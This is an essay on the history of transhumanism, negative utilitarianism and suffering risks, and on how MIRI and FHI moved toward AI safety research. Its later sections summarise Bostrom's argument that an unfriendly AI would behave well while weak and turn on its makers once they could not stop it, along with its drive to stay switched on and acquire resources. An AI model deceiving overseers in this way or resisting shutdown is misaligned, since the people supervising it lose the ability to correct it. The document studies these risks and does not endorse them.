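Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* compares Pearce's critics with the nineteenth-century doctors who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth, one of whom thought labour pains "most desirable". People do defend pains they are used to, as Bostrom and Ord's reversal test would predict. But other people watch over a patient under anaesthetic, while someone who never felt pain would have to look after their body alone.

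"All sentient life" includes wild animals. Pearce proposed altering predators so that they no longer needed to kill, and in 1995 he imagined self-replicating nanorobots relieving suffering in the oceans. According to Pearce, Bostrom thought the idea of fixing wild animals' suffering was "pretty crazy". Others took up the idea. In 2002, Pearce founded an Abolitionist Society with Pablo Stafforini and two other colleagues, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*.

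### A negative utilitarian among the transhumanists

Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness and suffering they cause. If *H* is all the happiness in a world and *S* all the suffering, a classical utilitarian tries to make *H* − *S* as large as possible. A negative utilitarian gives suffering more weight. A moderate negative utilitarian maximizes *H* − *kS*, with *k* greater than 1, while a strict one ignores happiness and minimizes *S*.

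An empty world then scores zero, the best possible score. It seems to follow that someone who could painlessly destroy the world ought to do so. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection against Karl Popper, who had proposed minimising suffering. Popper replied that he had meant only a rule of thumb for public policy. Toby Ord wrote in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) that this more or less ended the debate among academic philosophers.

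Pearce accepts the conclusion that Popper avoided. He told Sosis that he would press an imaginary "OFF button" to end life as evolution has made it. He added that this appals Bostrom, who thinks of life as fundamentally good. Pearce enjoys the irony that he started an association with Bostrom, a founder of existential-risk research.

They could do so because transhumanism is mostly a view about means. Members of the World Transhumanist Association had to agree that people should be free to change their biology, but not on how much happiness outweighs a given amount of pain. Pearce also has practical reasons to leave the button alone. No such button exists, and persuading people to stop having children would fail, because those who refused would raise the next generation. He therefore wants humanity to survive and rewrite the genome. A negative utilitarian who expected a surviving humanity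 to spread more suffering than it cured would have to reconsider this position.

### Felicifia and Brian Tomasik

Brian Tomasik, an American software engineer, took up that possibility on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. In December 2011 Robert Wiblin, an effective altruist, asked for examples of futures containing a great deal of suffering. Tomasik sketched some on the forum and developed them into an essay. He revised it until 2019, so parts of the argument are later than its date. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, described four ways in which colonising space could multiply suffering:

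- Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, or seed the galaxy with life. Most wild animals die painfully soon after birth.
- Scientists or machines might run computer simulations containing conscious beings.
- An advanced AI might rely on huge numbers of small learning programs, some of them able to feel pain. Tomasik called these "suffering subroutines".
- The worst source might be something nobody has thought of yet.

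Bostrom had argued that humanity should above all avoid existential disaster, because the future could be so large and so good. Tomasik agreed that it could be large, but he thought there was about a 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented, even with humans or their descendants in charge. He concluded that people who cared about suffering should try to make that future more humane if it happens, rather than try to ensure that it happens.

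The 70% figure covers only suffering, so a classical utilitarian could accept it and still want to colonise space if happy lives would greatly outnumber miserable ones.

Pearce had hoped for "cosmic rescue missions" to planets where animals suffer. Tomasik replied that nobody has found such planets, and that even if every planet had suffering animals, colonisation would probably still increase total suffering. Life on a planet's surface uses only a tiny share of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured the rest could run vastly more minds, and total suffering would rise unless hardly any of them suffered.

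That argument depends on computers being able to suffer, which is still an open question. Pearce thinks they cannot, and told Maitreya One that ordinary digital computers "will always be insentient zombies". If he is right, the simulations and subroutines cannot suffer, and most of the remaining worry is about animals.

Tomasik also considered a reason for humans to go first, which is that a crueller alien civilisation might otherwise take their place. Suppose that expansion under human control scores −0.5 and alien expansion scores −1. Humans should then go if the chance of aliens coming is above 50%. But humans might lose control of their own expansion, to an AI or through competition, and the result might be as bad as if aliens had come. If the chance of that is one half, human expansion scores

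½ × (−1) + ½ × (−0.5) = −0.75,

so it is better only if the chance of aliens is above 75%. Tomasik thought it hard to be that confident. The scores are inventions, but the calculation shows how much depends on whether anyone stays in control.

Another argument for survival is that people can learn more and stop expanding later if expansion turns out to be bad. Tomasik doubted they would stop. He expected that if people discovered a vast new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds.

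On Felicifia he also asked whether people like him should object to what the extinction-risk groups actually did. By March 2013 he had worked through the case of preventing nuclear war. He scored a good colonised future at +1 and a bad one at −1, so with odds of 30% and 70% colonisation was worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Preventing nuclear war would make colonisation likelier by 0.004, because the worst wars could end technological progress for good. It would also remove a 16% chance of a war that humanity survived but came out of crueller, which would make a colonised future 5% worse. He put the chance of colonisation at 20%. The total effect was

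−0.4 × 0.004 + 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2 = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0.

Tomasik admitted that he had chosen the numbers to balance, though he found them plausible. He judged FHI's research not obviously harmful. He thought MIRI's work was at least "not very negative", since he couldn't tell whether a friendly AI would cause more suffering than one whose only goal was making paperclips. On 19 March he added that he had become less convinced, and more worried that preventing extinction might cause suffering on an enormous scale.

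### The Foundational Research Institute and s-risks

Tomasik helped found the Foundational Research Institute in 2013 to study how to reduce future suffering. It was later based in Berlin and became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. Its researchers included Lukas Gloor and Kaj Sotala, who had earlier worked for MIRI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. Pearce later joined its advisory board.

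In September 2016 the institute published the essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, now on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site. It criticized the usual practice of discussing only two futures, extinction and utopia. A year later Sotala and Gloor made the case in an academic journal, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). They defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far more than all the suffering on Earth so far.

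Sotala and Gloor started from Bostrom's classification, in which the worst harms are terminal. Many people think some fates are worse than death, such as long torture that ends in death, so they added a level beyond "terminal", which they called "hellish", and applied it to civilisations as well as individuals. Bostrom had put "hellish" in a chart in 2013 without giving an example. Sotala and Gloor then distinguished three outcomes.

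| Outcome | What happens | Could a classical utilitarian accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, part of the population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history | Possibly, as the price of even more happiness |
| Net suffering | At some time, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones | Possibly, if happy lives outnumber them in the end |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among all who ever live | No |

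An s-risk therefore need not be an existential risk. A future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ miserable ones would have only one miserable being for every ten billion happy ones, and by most measures it would be a great success. But it would also contain far more misery than there has ever been on Earth.

Bostrom had already described one possible source in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that simulates human beings to study their psychology. If the simulations are detailed enough, they may be conscious, and the AI might put them through terrible experiences and then delete them. Bostrom called this "mind crime". Isolating the AI from the outside world would not protect the simulated people, because they would be inside it.

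Sotala and Gloor expected suffering subroutines to arise from similar indifference. Animals evolved to feel pain, perhaps because pain is the simplest way to steer behaviour. A superintelligence that needed billions of workers might, for the same reason, build them to feel pain, and unlike people it would have no reason to feel sorry for them.

Even an AI with defensible values might send out robots that suffer. Bostrom had estimated that each second's delay in colonising space loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives, or nearly 10¹⁹ a day. An AI that took this estimate literally and gave happiness and suffering equal weight might decide that waiting for a kinder design would lose too many potential lives.

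They also worried about an AI that got human values nearly right. An AI that ignores people might kill them all, but one that has learned what people value also has the information needed to produce the opposite. One sign error would turn a machine that maximises what people value, *V*, into one that maximises −*V*. A partial success in AI safety could therefore be worse than a complete failure. Yudkowsky also took this danger seriously, and in 2017 he proposed building AIs without a full description of human values, so that no small error could lead them to make people suffer.

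There is evidence on both sides about how likely any of this is. Technology has often increased suffering. Farmers slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and better ships made the Atlantic slave trade possible. But Sotala and Gloor cite an argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", and would give up factory farming if meat grown from cells were cheaper. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that if pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, even slightly kind civilisations would deliberately create more pleasure than pain. His argument is a good reason to doubt that suffering would exceed happiness overall, but it doesn't rule out astronomical amounts of both.

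Bostrom had rejected the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. If the worst case is extinction whatever anyone does, people following the rule should enjoy themselves while they can. Sotala and Gloor replied that hellish outcomes would be worse than extinction, so people following the rule should work to prevent them.

### How much should suffering count?

Someone can want to prevent s-risks without being a negative utilitarian, since almost every moral view counts extreme suffering as bad. People disagree when an action reduces s-risks but increases another danger, or the reverse. Sotala and Gloor collected reasons for giving suffering more weight in such cases.

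One argument for giving priority to reducing suffering is that help matters more the worse off someone is. Another is that no one suffers a loss by never being born, whereas a person born into misery does suffer, so making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. Many also feel that nothing can make up for torture. Pearce wrote in 1995 that no amount of happiness enjoyed by others could justify "the indescribable horrors of Auschwitz". Finally, Epicureans and Buddhists have held that happiness is the absence of suffering, and that pleasure is good only because it stops us from wanting something else.

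Critics of the strict version object that, if only suffering counts, it would be better for a world of blissful people not to exist than for one of them to prick a finger. A negative utilitarian can answer, as in a discussion on BLTC Research's pages, that nobody lives in such a world, and that real suffering is sometimes so dreadful that people kill themselves to escape it. This is true, but it defends the theory only in practice. Counting only severe suffering avoids this objection, but then the fate of the world may depend on an arbitrary line between severe and mild suffering.

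Sotala and Gloor acknowledged that philosophers have found it very difficult to build an acceptable theory around the idea that creating happy people is neutral.

The EA Forum essay *Against Negative Utilitarianism* questions the intuition about torture. People often treat the astronomically improbable as impossible, and they may make a similar mistake when they judge that no amount of good could outweigh something terrible. Yudkowsky's example of the drowning birds also suggests that people judge very large amounts badly, but this could equally lead them to underrate the suffering of billions. Tomasik replied in December 2021 that people's intuitions conflict, and that their conclusions depend on which intuitions they treat as most fundamental.

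Knutsson (2017) answered the objection about destroying the world by pointing out that classical utilitarians face a similar problem. If someone could kill everybody and replace them with happier beings, *H* − *S* would rise, and classical utilitarianism would seem to require doing so. The objection is therefore a poor reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, though it may be a good reason to reject both theories. According to Socrethics, some supporters avoid the objection by adding human rights as a limit on what anyone may do to reduce suffering.

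The view has more support than Ord's summary suggests. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-Point Critique of Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian* lists several academic philosophers with similar positions, including Clark Wolf, Thomas Metzinger and Joseph Mendola. But the list includes people with both strict and moderate versions of the view, and one man on it called himself only "sort of" a negative utilitarian. Ord was surprised to find that some of his friends in effective altruism held the view.

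### Reasons to cooperate

Since neither side could refute the other, they had to decide how to treat each other. Tomasik argued that suffering reducers should not try to stop space colonisation, because somebody would probably go ahead anyway, and those who did would end up with most of the power. He also thought open opposition might make suffering reducers as unpopular as eugenicists. He wanted to offer a bargain in which suffering reducers would accept colonisation if its supporters took stronger measures against future suffering.

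He compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the best strategies never cheated first but punished cheating. Likewise, if one donor planned to give $1,000 to promote colonisation and another planned to give $1,000 to oppose it, both would do better to give the money to a project they both supported.

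Tomasik resisted the argument at first, and credited Carl Shulman, who had worked for the Singularity Institute, with persuading him. The comparison with the game is weaker than it looks, because the threat of punishment stops the players from cheating, and suffering reducers had little to threaten anyone with. Tomasik knew they were the smaller side. On Felicifia he worried that if he brought four new people into effective altruism, three might support colonisation.

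Sotala and Gloor proposed looking for work that would reduce either the risk of extinction or the risk of astronomical suffering without increasing the other. Their examples included preventing an AI arms race and most research on giving AI human values. They also suggested fail-safes that would make an AI fall back on a simple, harmless goal if its main goal failed a safety test. They warned that this fallback goal shouldn't be to reduce suffering, because a rival AI could then get its way by threatening to create more of it.

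Stuart Armstrong of FHI gave them comments on the paper. Some supporters of colonisation later accepted part of the argument. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, grants that s-risks belong in any discussion of humanity's future in space, but warns that too much scepticism could prevent that future. The two sides cooperated through discussion and shared research, and neither had to change its values.

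### How far the ideas travelled

Concern for machines that might suffer had long been part of transhumanism. The Declaration of 1998 covered the well-being of "artificial intellects". In a survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 70% of members supported human rights for robots that think and feel like people and pose no threat. Jamie Harris of the Sentience Institute, a think tank that works to widen the circle of beings people care about, studied how much of this concern had reached academic writing.

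Harris began *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) with 294 publications on whether people owe moral consideration to artificial beings, obtained the full text of 270, and searched those for names and phrases. The count for each name leaves out that person's own publications.

| Search term | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 216 | 80.0% |
| "Science fiction" | 101 | 37.4% |
| Bostrom | 71 | 26.6% |
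| Yudkowsky | 35 | 13.0% |
| Transhumanism | 15 | 5.6% |
| "Mind crime" | 13 | 4.8% |
| Tomasik | 8 | 3.0% |
| "Effective altruism" | 7 | 2.6% |

Harris did not check the results by hand, so some may be false matches. A search for "transhumanism" would also miss a text that has only "transhumanist". A mention does not necessarily show influence, either. Harris found that academics often cited the transhumanists, but usually on other subjects, such as how new technology would affect human society.

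The neglect was mutual. Lawyers and futurists had written about rights for robots since the 1980s, but Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Moravec did not cite that work. Tomasik also read within the network. Six of the seven references in his 2011 essay were to people from the transhumanist and effective altruist communities, and both people he thanked came from those communities. Seven references are a small sample, and he cited a much wider range of authors in a 2014 article. Still, the references fit the rest of his story, since Wiblin had asked the question, Bostrom had supplied the picture of the future and Shulman had changed Tomasik's mind about strategy.

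His ideas stayed mostly among the same people. Through Google Scholar, Harris found 20 publications with the phrase "suffering subroutines", and at least half were by Tomasik or other writers associated with the Center on Long-Term Risk. Bostrom had a much larger academic readership, but few of the writers who mentioned him connected him with the movement he had helped to organise. At least 56 of the 71 publications that mention him do not contain the word "transhumanism".

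## How the existential-risk groups drew away from transhumanism, 2010–2014

Bostrom left the Humanity+ board in January 2010. By 2014 his institute had given up most of its research on human enhancement, and the Singularity Institute had sold its conference and its name. Both groups drew away from transhumanism through a series of practical decisions, without announcing a break. Some of these decisions followed criticism from people who knew the groups well.

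### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was chair of Humanity+ and an adviser to the Singularity Institute when he attacked the institute's main argument in October 2010, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He wrote that the only research he had directed there was on OpenCog, an AI project the institute had helped to fund, and that the institute lost interest in OpenCog after Vassar took charge. His old title of director of research therefore overstates his part in the institute's work. He also mentioned that Vassar sat on the Humanity+ board, which brings the number of people known to have held posts at both organisations to three.

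Goertzel wrote the essay because the institute's sympathisers had filled the comments on an earlier post about his project. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being certain of safety was "committing the Holocaust". He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief behind such comments, that an advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) will very probably wipe out humanity unless its builders have first proved it safe. He had not found a clear written argument for this, so he put one together from what he had heard and read:

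1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. If that happens to an AGI without a provably safe design, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist.

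Goertzel found the first premise plausible, though he wondered if great intelligence might bring empathy. He rejected the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had plainly matched a very intelligent human, and he expected gradual progress until then. He complained that the institute's supporters had shown that something frightening could happen and then treated it as likely.

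He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about a mathematical model might not hold for a real machine, because scientists may be wrong about the physical laws the machine obeys. It would also require turning "safe" into a precise goal, and nobody knew how to do that. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on affordable hardware would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

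Goertzel proposed starting with simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and household robots, and studying how they behaved. Once researchers had a theory based on experiments, humanity could decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He worried more about malicious people using early AGIs than about the machines themselves.

On Less Wrong, one reader replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the second premise. The reader argued that it was hard to get human values into a machine in the first place, and that most AGI programmers underestimated the difficulty. This version of the argument is better because nobody will pick a mind at random, so the first premise matters only if programmers who try to build a friendly mind are likely to fail. Another reader questioned Goertzel's statement that Bostrom, like Hanson and Kurzweil, rejected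 the Scary Idea, since Goertzel had given no source for it.

Neither reply dealt with the speed of takeoff, on which his plan depends. Researchers can learn from their mistakes if early AGIs improve slowly, but the experiments themselves are dangerous if one of them might improve suddenly. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated this question on their blog in 2008 without reaching agreement.

This was a quarrel among transhumanists. Goertzel hoped to become "a transhuman superbeing", and he counted deaths from disease during a delay to AGI as a harm of caution. He answered the Holocaust comment with his own slogan, that anyone who holds back beneficial AGI is "killing my grandma". IEET also published the essay, which brought it to the technoprogressive wing of the movement.

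Luke Muehlhauser became the institute's executive director in November 2011 and still shared Goertzel's hopes. In January 2012, the two began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* with the points on which they seemed to agree, including that involuntary death is bad, that the right technology can prevent it, and that people can enhance themselves by merging with machines.

### Karnofsky and "tool AI"

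People kept asking the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. In May 2012, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on Less Wrong, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend it. He thought existential risk was a promising cause for donors, but he criticized the institute and its argument. He did not criticize its transhumanism.

He first supposed that the institute had designed an AGI with a Friendly goal and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance that switching it on would lead to disaster at more than 90%. Cryptographers regularly prove that a system is secure and then discover a mistake in the proof, or in the definition of "secure". An AGI might also have the right goal but a wrong picture of the world. The plan also allowed no testing along the way, and complex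 plans usually fail without it.

He also put the chance that the whole distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out irrelevant or meaningless at over 90%, because other advances would have changed the problem by then. If both figures are right, the chance that the institute's theory would be relevant and also good enough is less than

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

Karnofsky had no calculation behind either figure, and said that he lacked a tight argument for the first.

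Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine. A program can calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given a set of data. An "agent" then carries out that action, while a "tool" displays it with its likely consequences and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but it does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked this way or could easily be made to, and that an AGI could too. Researchers could then, in his view, use a tool AGI to work out how to build a safe agent. He argued that the institute might be making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging people to build agents.

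He had already heard some replies and answered them. He argued that a tool that needed more information could ask for it instead of going out to collect it. A rival who built an agent to gain power would already be ignoring ordinary caution and was unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so he saw security as the remedy for reckless builders.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky each wrote a long reply to Karnofsky. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but said that not trying was worse, because an AGI built without such work would almost certainly be unfriendly. He thought Karnofsky's first objection was persuasive only if tool AI offered a better way.

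Yudkowsky argued that AI planning tools were less safe than they sounded. Unlike a simple route finder, a planner for hard problems cannot examine every possible plan. It has to invent plans, which people may be unable to check. If it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, for example, they have to trust the answer.

The display step is also a problem, because the programmer has to specify what makes a good report. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the report accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. A programmer might instead reward reports that lead to good outcomes, but that would also reward false reports when they lead to good outcomes.

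He added that much software acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders far faster than people could approve them. Other scientists had each proposed a different "obvious" answer to the danger of AI, so he did not think it negligent to have missed this one. Whichever design proved best, judging it would require the specialists the institute wanted to train. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might build an agent because agents are more powerful.

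Later events partly support both sides. Companies first sold general language models that mainly answered questions, much as Karnofsky expected, then adapted the same kind of model to act on its own, as Muehlhauser had feared. Because that adaptation was fairly easy, the distinction between tool and agent gives less protection than Karnofsky hoped.

### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky thought the institute published little for its size and spent too much time on Less Wrong and rationality training. Its two most impressive supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, did not seem to share its views on Friendly AI. Its staff and admirers appeared to believe that they reasoned better than other people, but he saw no achievements to support this. He had enjoyed the Sequences but did not think they proved their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball would not prove that their writer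 could play.

In November 2009 the institute discovered that someone had stolen $118,803, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky blamed poor hiring or weak controls, and found the institute's public explanation inadequate. He advised donors to hold their money back, perhaps in a fund reserved for existential risk, until a better organisation appeared or the institute improved.

Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either right or ones the institute had never clearly answered. He most readily accepted those about its past management. He wrote that two former employees had taken the money, and that the institute had won court judgments against both but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. It had closed some of its bank accounts, and at least three staff members and the treasurer now checked the rest regularly. He defended the outreach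 through Less Wrong and the Summit as a way to find the few million dollars a year and the gifted mathematicians that a research team would need.

Some readers donated in support. The first to comment on his reply gave $3,000, and another gave $1,100. Karnofsky later became an advocate of work on AI risk, partly because he came to think that no group of experts had good reasons for ignoring it, as he explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016).

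### The sale of the Summit and the name

The reforms had begun before Karnofsky published. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, and the institute adopted a strategic plan that August. Muehlhauser wrote in a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute was already "undergoing comprehensive changes". In 2012 it moved its rationality training into a separate body, CFAR.

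On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, was a Californian organisation that taught students and business leaders about fast-changing technologies. It planned to enlarge the Summit and add subjects such as energy, medicine and design. The year before, in an exchange with Karnofsky published by GiveWell (2011), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the institute, had defended the Summit as a place to discuss and spread ideas about AI risk.

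The sale included the Singularity Institute's brand and web address, so the institute had to find another name. Muehlhauser said in the press release that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. The institute told supporters in its December newsletter that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team rather than daily operations. Muehlhauser summed up twelve years of recruiting as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research."

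MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January in *We are now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". It deliberately chose a dull name, modelled on those of university departments.

The change also ended some personal links with transhumanist groups. Vassar had left in 2012 to start a medical research company. Anissimov, the media director and reportedly a founder of the Immortality Institute, left in January 2013.

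### The turn to mathematics

According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, most of the institute's effort from 2006 until early 2013 went into outreach. In April 2013, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) explained that the institute would now do much less outreach. MIRI doubted that more publicity would achieve much, and FHI and Cambridge's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had prestige it could not match. It would concentrate on the parts of Friendly AI theory it could state mathematically.

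One of these was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system *T* and wants to build an improved successor that also uses *T*. It would like to know in advance that the successor's proofs are reliable, so that for every statement *P*:

if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true.

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only for statements *P* that it can already prove. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. An AI that reasoned in *T* could safely approve a successor that used a weaker system, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before.

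Four people had spent a week on a related problem in November 2012, at MIRI's first research workshop. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent, sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The group found that a system could come close if it assigned probabilities to sentences instead of calling them true or false. It could then describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but never exactly.

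MIRI had practical reasons for choosing mathematical problems. A workshop cost only about $5,000. Mathematicians could find the work interesting without sharing MIRI's opinions about AI, whereas its strategy research relied on assumptions that many academics rejected. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. There was good reason to expect academics to read the work, but whether it would make a real AI safer depended on whether future AIs would reason by formal proof.

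MIRI kept some of its old habits. When Karnofsky questioned its staff again in October 2013, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft", according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). But the change of direction lasted, and in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) MIRI left most outreach to FHI, the Cambridge centre and others, and promised still more technical research.

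### FHI and *Superintelligence*

FHI shifted its focus over the same years, with less argument. Sandberg recalled that its work on cognitive enhancement had begun to wind down by 2010. Academics and the public were still interested in the ethics of enhancement, but the staff had come to expect it to matter much less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. Sandberg continued to work on the ethics of neuroscience.

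Meanwhile Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference on AI and passed round an early manuscript. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Dewey had been a research associate of the Singularity Institute, so the two groups were still sharing people as their ties to Humanity+ weakened.

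*Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Bostrom argues in it that people will probably build machines far more intelligent than themselves at some point, and that the last stage could be fast. He expresses the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. People supply the effort at first, but once the machine supplies most of it, the effort grows with the machine's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom expected an explosive takeoff, but nobody had measured recalcitrance, so the formula clarifies the old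 dispute with Hanson but doesn't settle it.

A project with a large enough lead might gain control of the world. The outcome would then depend on the machine's goals, and Bostrom argued that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Very different goals also lead to some of the same intermediate aims. A machine built to make paperclips and one built to prove theorems would both do better if they stayed switched on, kept their goals unchanged and acquired more resources. An unfriendly machine would therefore have reason to behave well while it was weak and to act against its makers only when they could no longer stop it. Good behaviour in tests would prove little, which is an objection to Goertzel's plan to learn from artificial toddlers.

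Bostrom also discussed tool AI, and did not think that calling a program a tool made it safe. If it searches widely enough for solutions, it may find one that its users never imagined and would not want. He concluded that researchers needed to learn how to control a superintelligence before anyone built one. His answer to the question in one chapter's title, "Is the default outcome doom?", comes close to the Scary Idea that Goertzel had thought Bostrom rejected. The argument is weakest if many projects advance together, or if machines do not pursue fixed goals as single-mindedly as he describes.

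A good deal of transhumanism remained in the book. Bostrom treated whole brain emulation and the genetic enhancement of intelligence as other routes to superintelligence. For the second he drew on a paper he had written with Carl Shulman on choosing among embryos, which MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists among the institute's own output. Suppose that the genes of one couple's embryos make a difference to IQ with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of *n* embryos then beats the average by 7.5 points multiplied by a number that grows slowly with *n*:

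- Best of 2: 0.56 × 7.5 ≈ 4 points
- Best of 10: 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 12 points
- Best of 100: 2.51 × 7.5 ≈ 19 points

These gains assume that doctors could read the relevant genes perfectly. Larger ones would need selection over several generations.

In 2006, FHI was asking whether people should be free to enhance themselves. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asks how enhancement would affect the arrival of AI. Cleverer people might build AI sooner, but they might also be better at controlling it, which depends more on foresight than on trial and error. Bostrom also estimated that emulated minds could one day live at least 10⁵⁸ lives in space, and he again acknowledged that people who care mainly about those now alive have a reason to want AI sooner. Readers who disliked these ideas could still accept the book's warning about AI.

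### Humanity+ after 2012

Humanity+ kept pursuing the older goals of longer lives and human enhancement. Natasha Vita-More led it, first as chair and later as executive director, and Goertzel stayed on the board. It continued to hold conferences and publish its magazine online, but the Singularity Institute's president and FHI's director were no longer on its board.

Transhumanists outside the association drew some of the public attention. In October 2014 the writer Zoltan Istvan founded a Transhumanist Party and began campaigning for the American presidency on a promise to conquer death. By then, someone worried about AI could join MIRI's workshops or read Bostrom without coming into contact with the association.

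### Priorities, reputation and money

FHI's staff lost interest in enhancement mostly because they decided that other subjects mattered more. Bostrom's AI chapter was already growing before either Goertzel or Karnofsky published. The end of the European grant for enhancement research in 2008 may also have contributed. Embarrassment about transhumanism is a poor explanation, because in June 2013 three FHI researchers were still willing to let newspapers report that they had signed up for cryonics.

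At the Singularity Institute, priorities and reputation are harder to separate. The institute had wanted to work on Friendly AI for a decade. Muehlhauser said it finally had enough supporters to begin, which fits the way it set aside the money from the Summit. But it chose its new name, MIRI, to suit researchers, and it focused on mathematics partly because academics would take notice. Neither the announcement of the name nor the strategy for 2013 mentions transhumanism. MIRI wanted to drop the word "Singularity", which many outsiders probably associated closely with transhumanism. As far as the dialogue with Goertzel shows, its leaders had not changed their minds about death or enhancement.

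Karnofsky's advice to withhold donations gave the institute a reason to look more professional and publish more research. But the Summit had helped it find donors, and selling the conference meant losing that source of donors. Existing supporters paid for the transition, and several offered to match up to $115,000 in gifts that winter. The largest sums arrived too late to have prompted the change. FHI's income rose substantially only after *Superintelligence* had succeeded, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016. By July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

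## Who paid for the network, 2005–2019

Open Philanthropy gave its millions only after the network had formed. Before then, FHI and the Singularity Institute each ran on a few hundred thousand pounds or dollars a year, and each got a large part of that from a single backer. FHI's was a school within its own university, and the Singularity Institute's was Peter Thiel, a libertarian investor who also gave money for anti-ageing research and for cities at sea.

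### An institute on university money

In a footnote to his history of FHI, Sandberg set out where its early income came from.

| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| One private donor, to supplement that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
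| Other private donors | before 2016 | £760,000 |

He divided FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. It is not quite clear whether the £760,000 already includes the gift of £225,000. If it doesn't, as the table assumes, the total is

£1.3m + £1.2m + £0.225m + £0.9m + £0.76m ≈ £4.4 million,

and the three shares are 57%, 21% and 22%. If it does, the total is about £4.2 million and the shares are 60%, 22% and 18%. Both sets round to 60/20/20.

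The split leaves out grants for particular research projects. The European Union paid for the enhancement work of 2006 to 2008, FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty.

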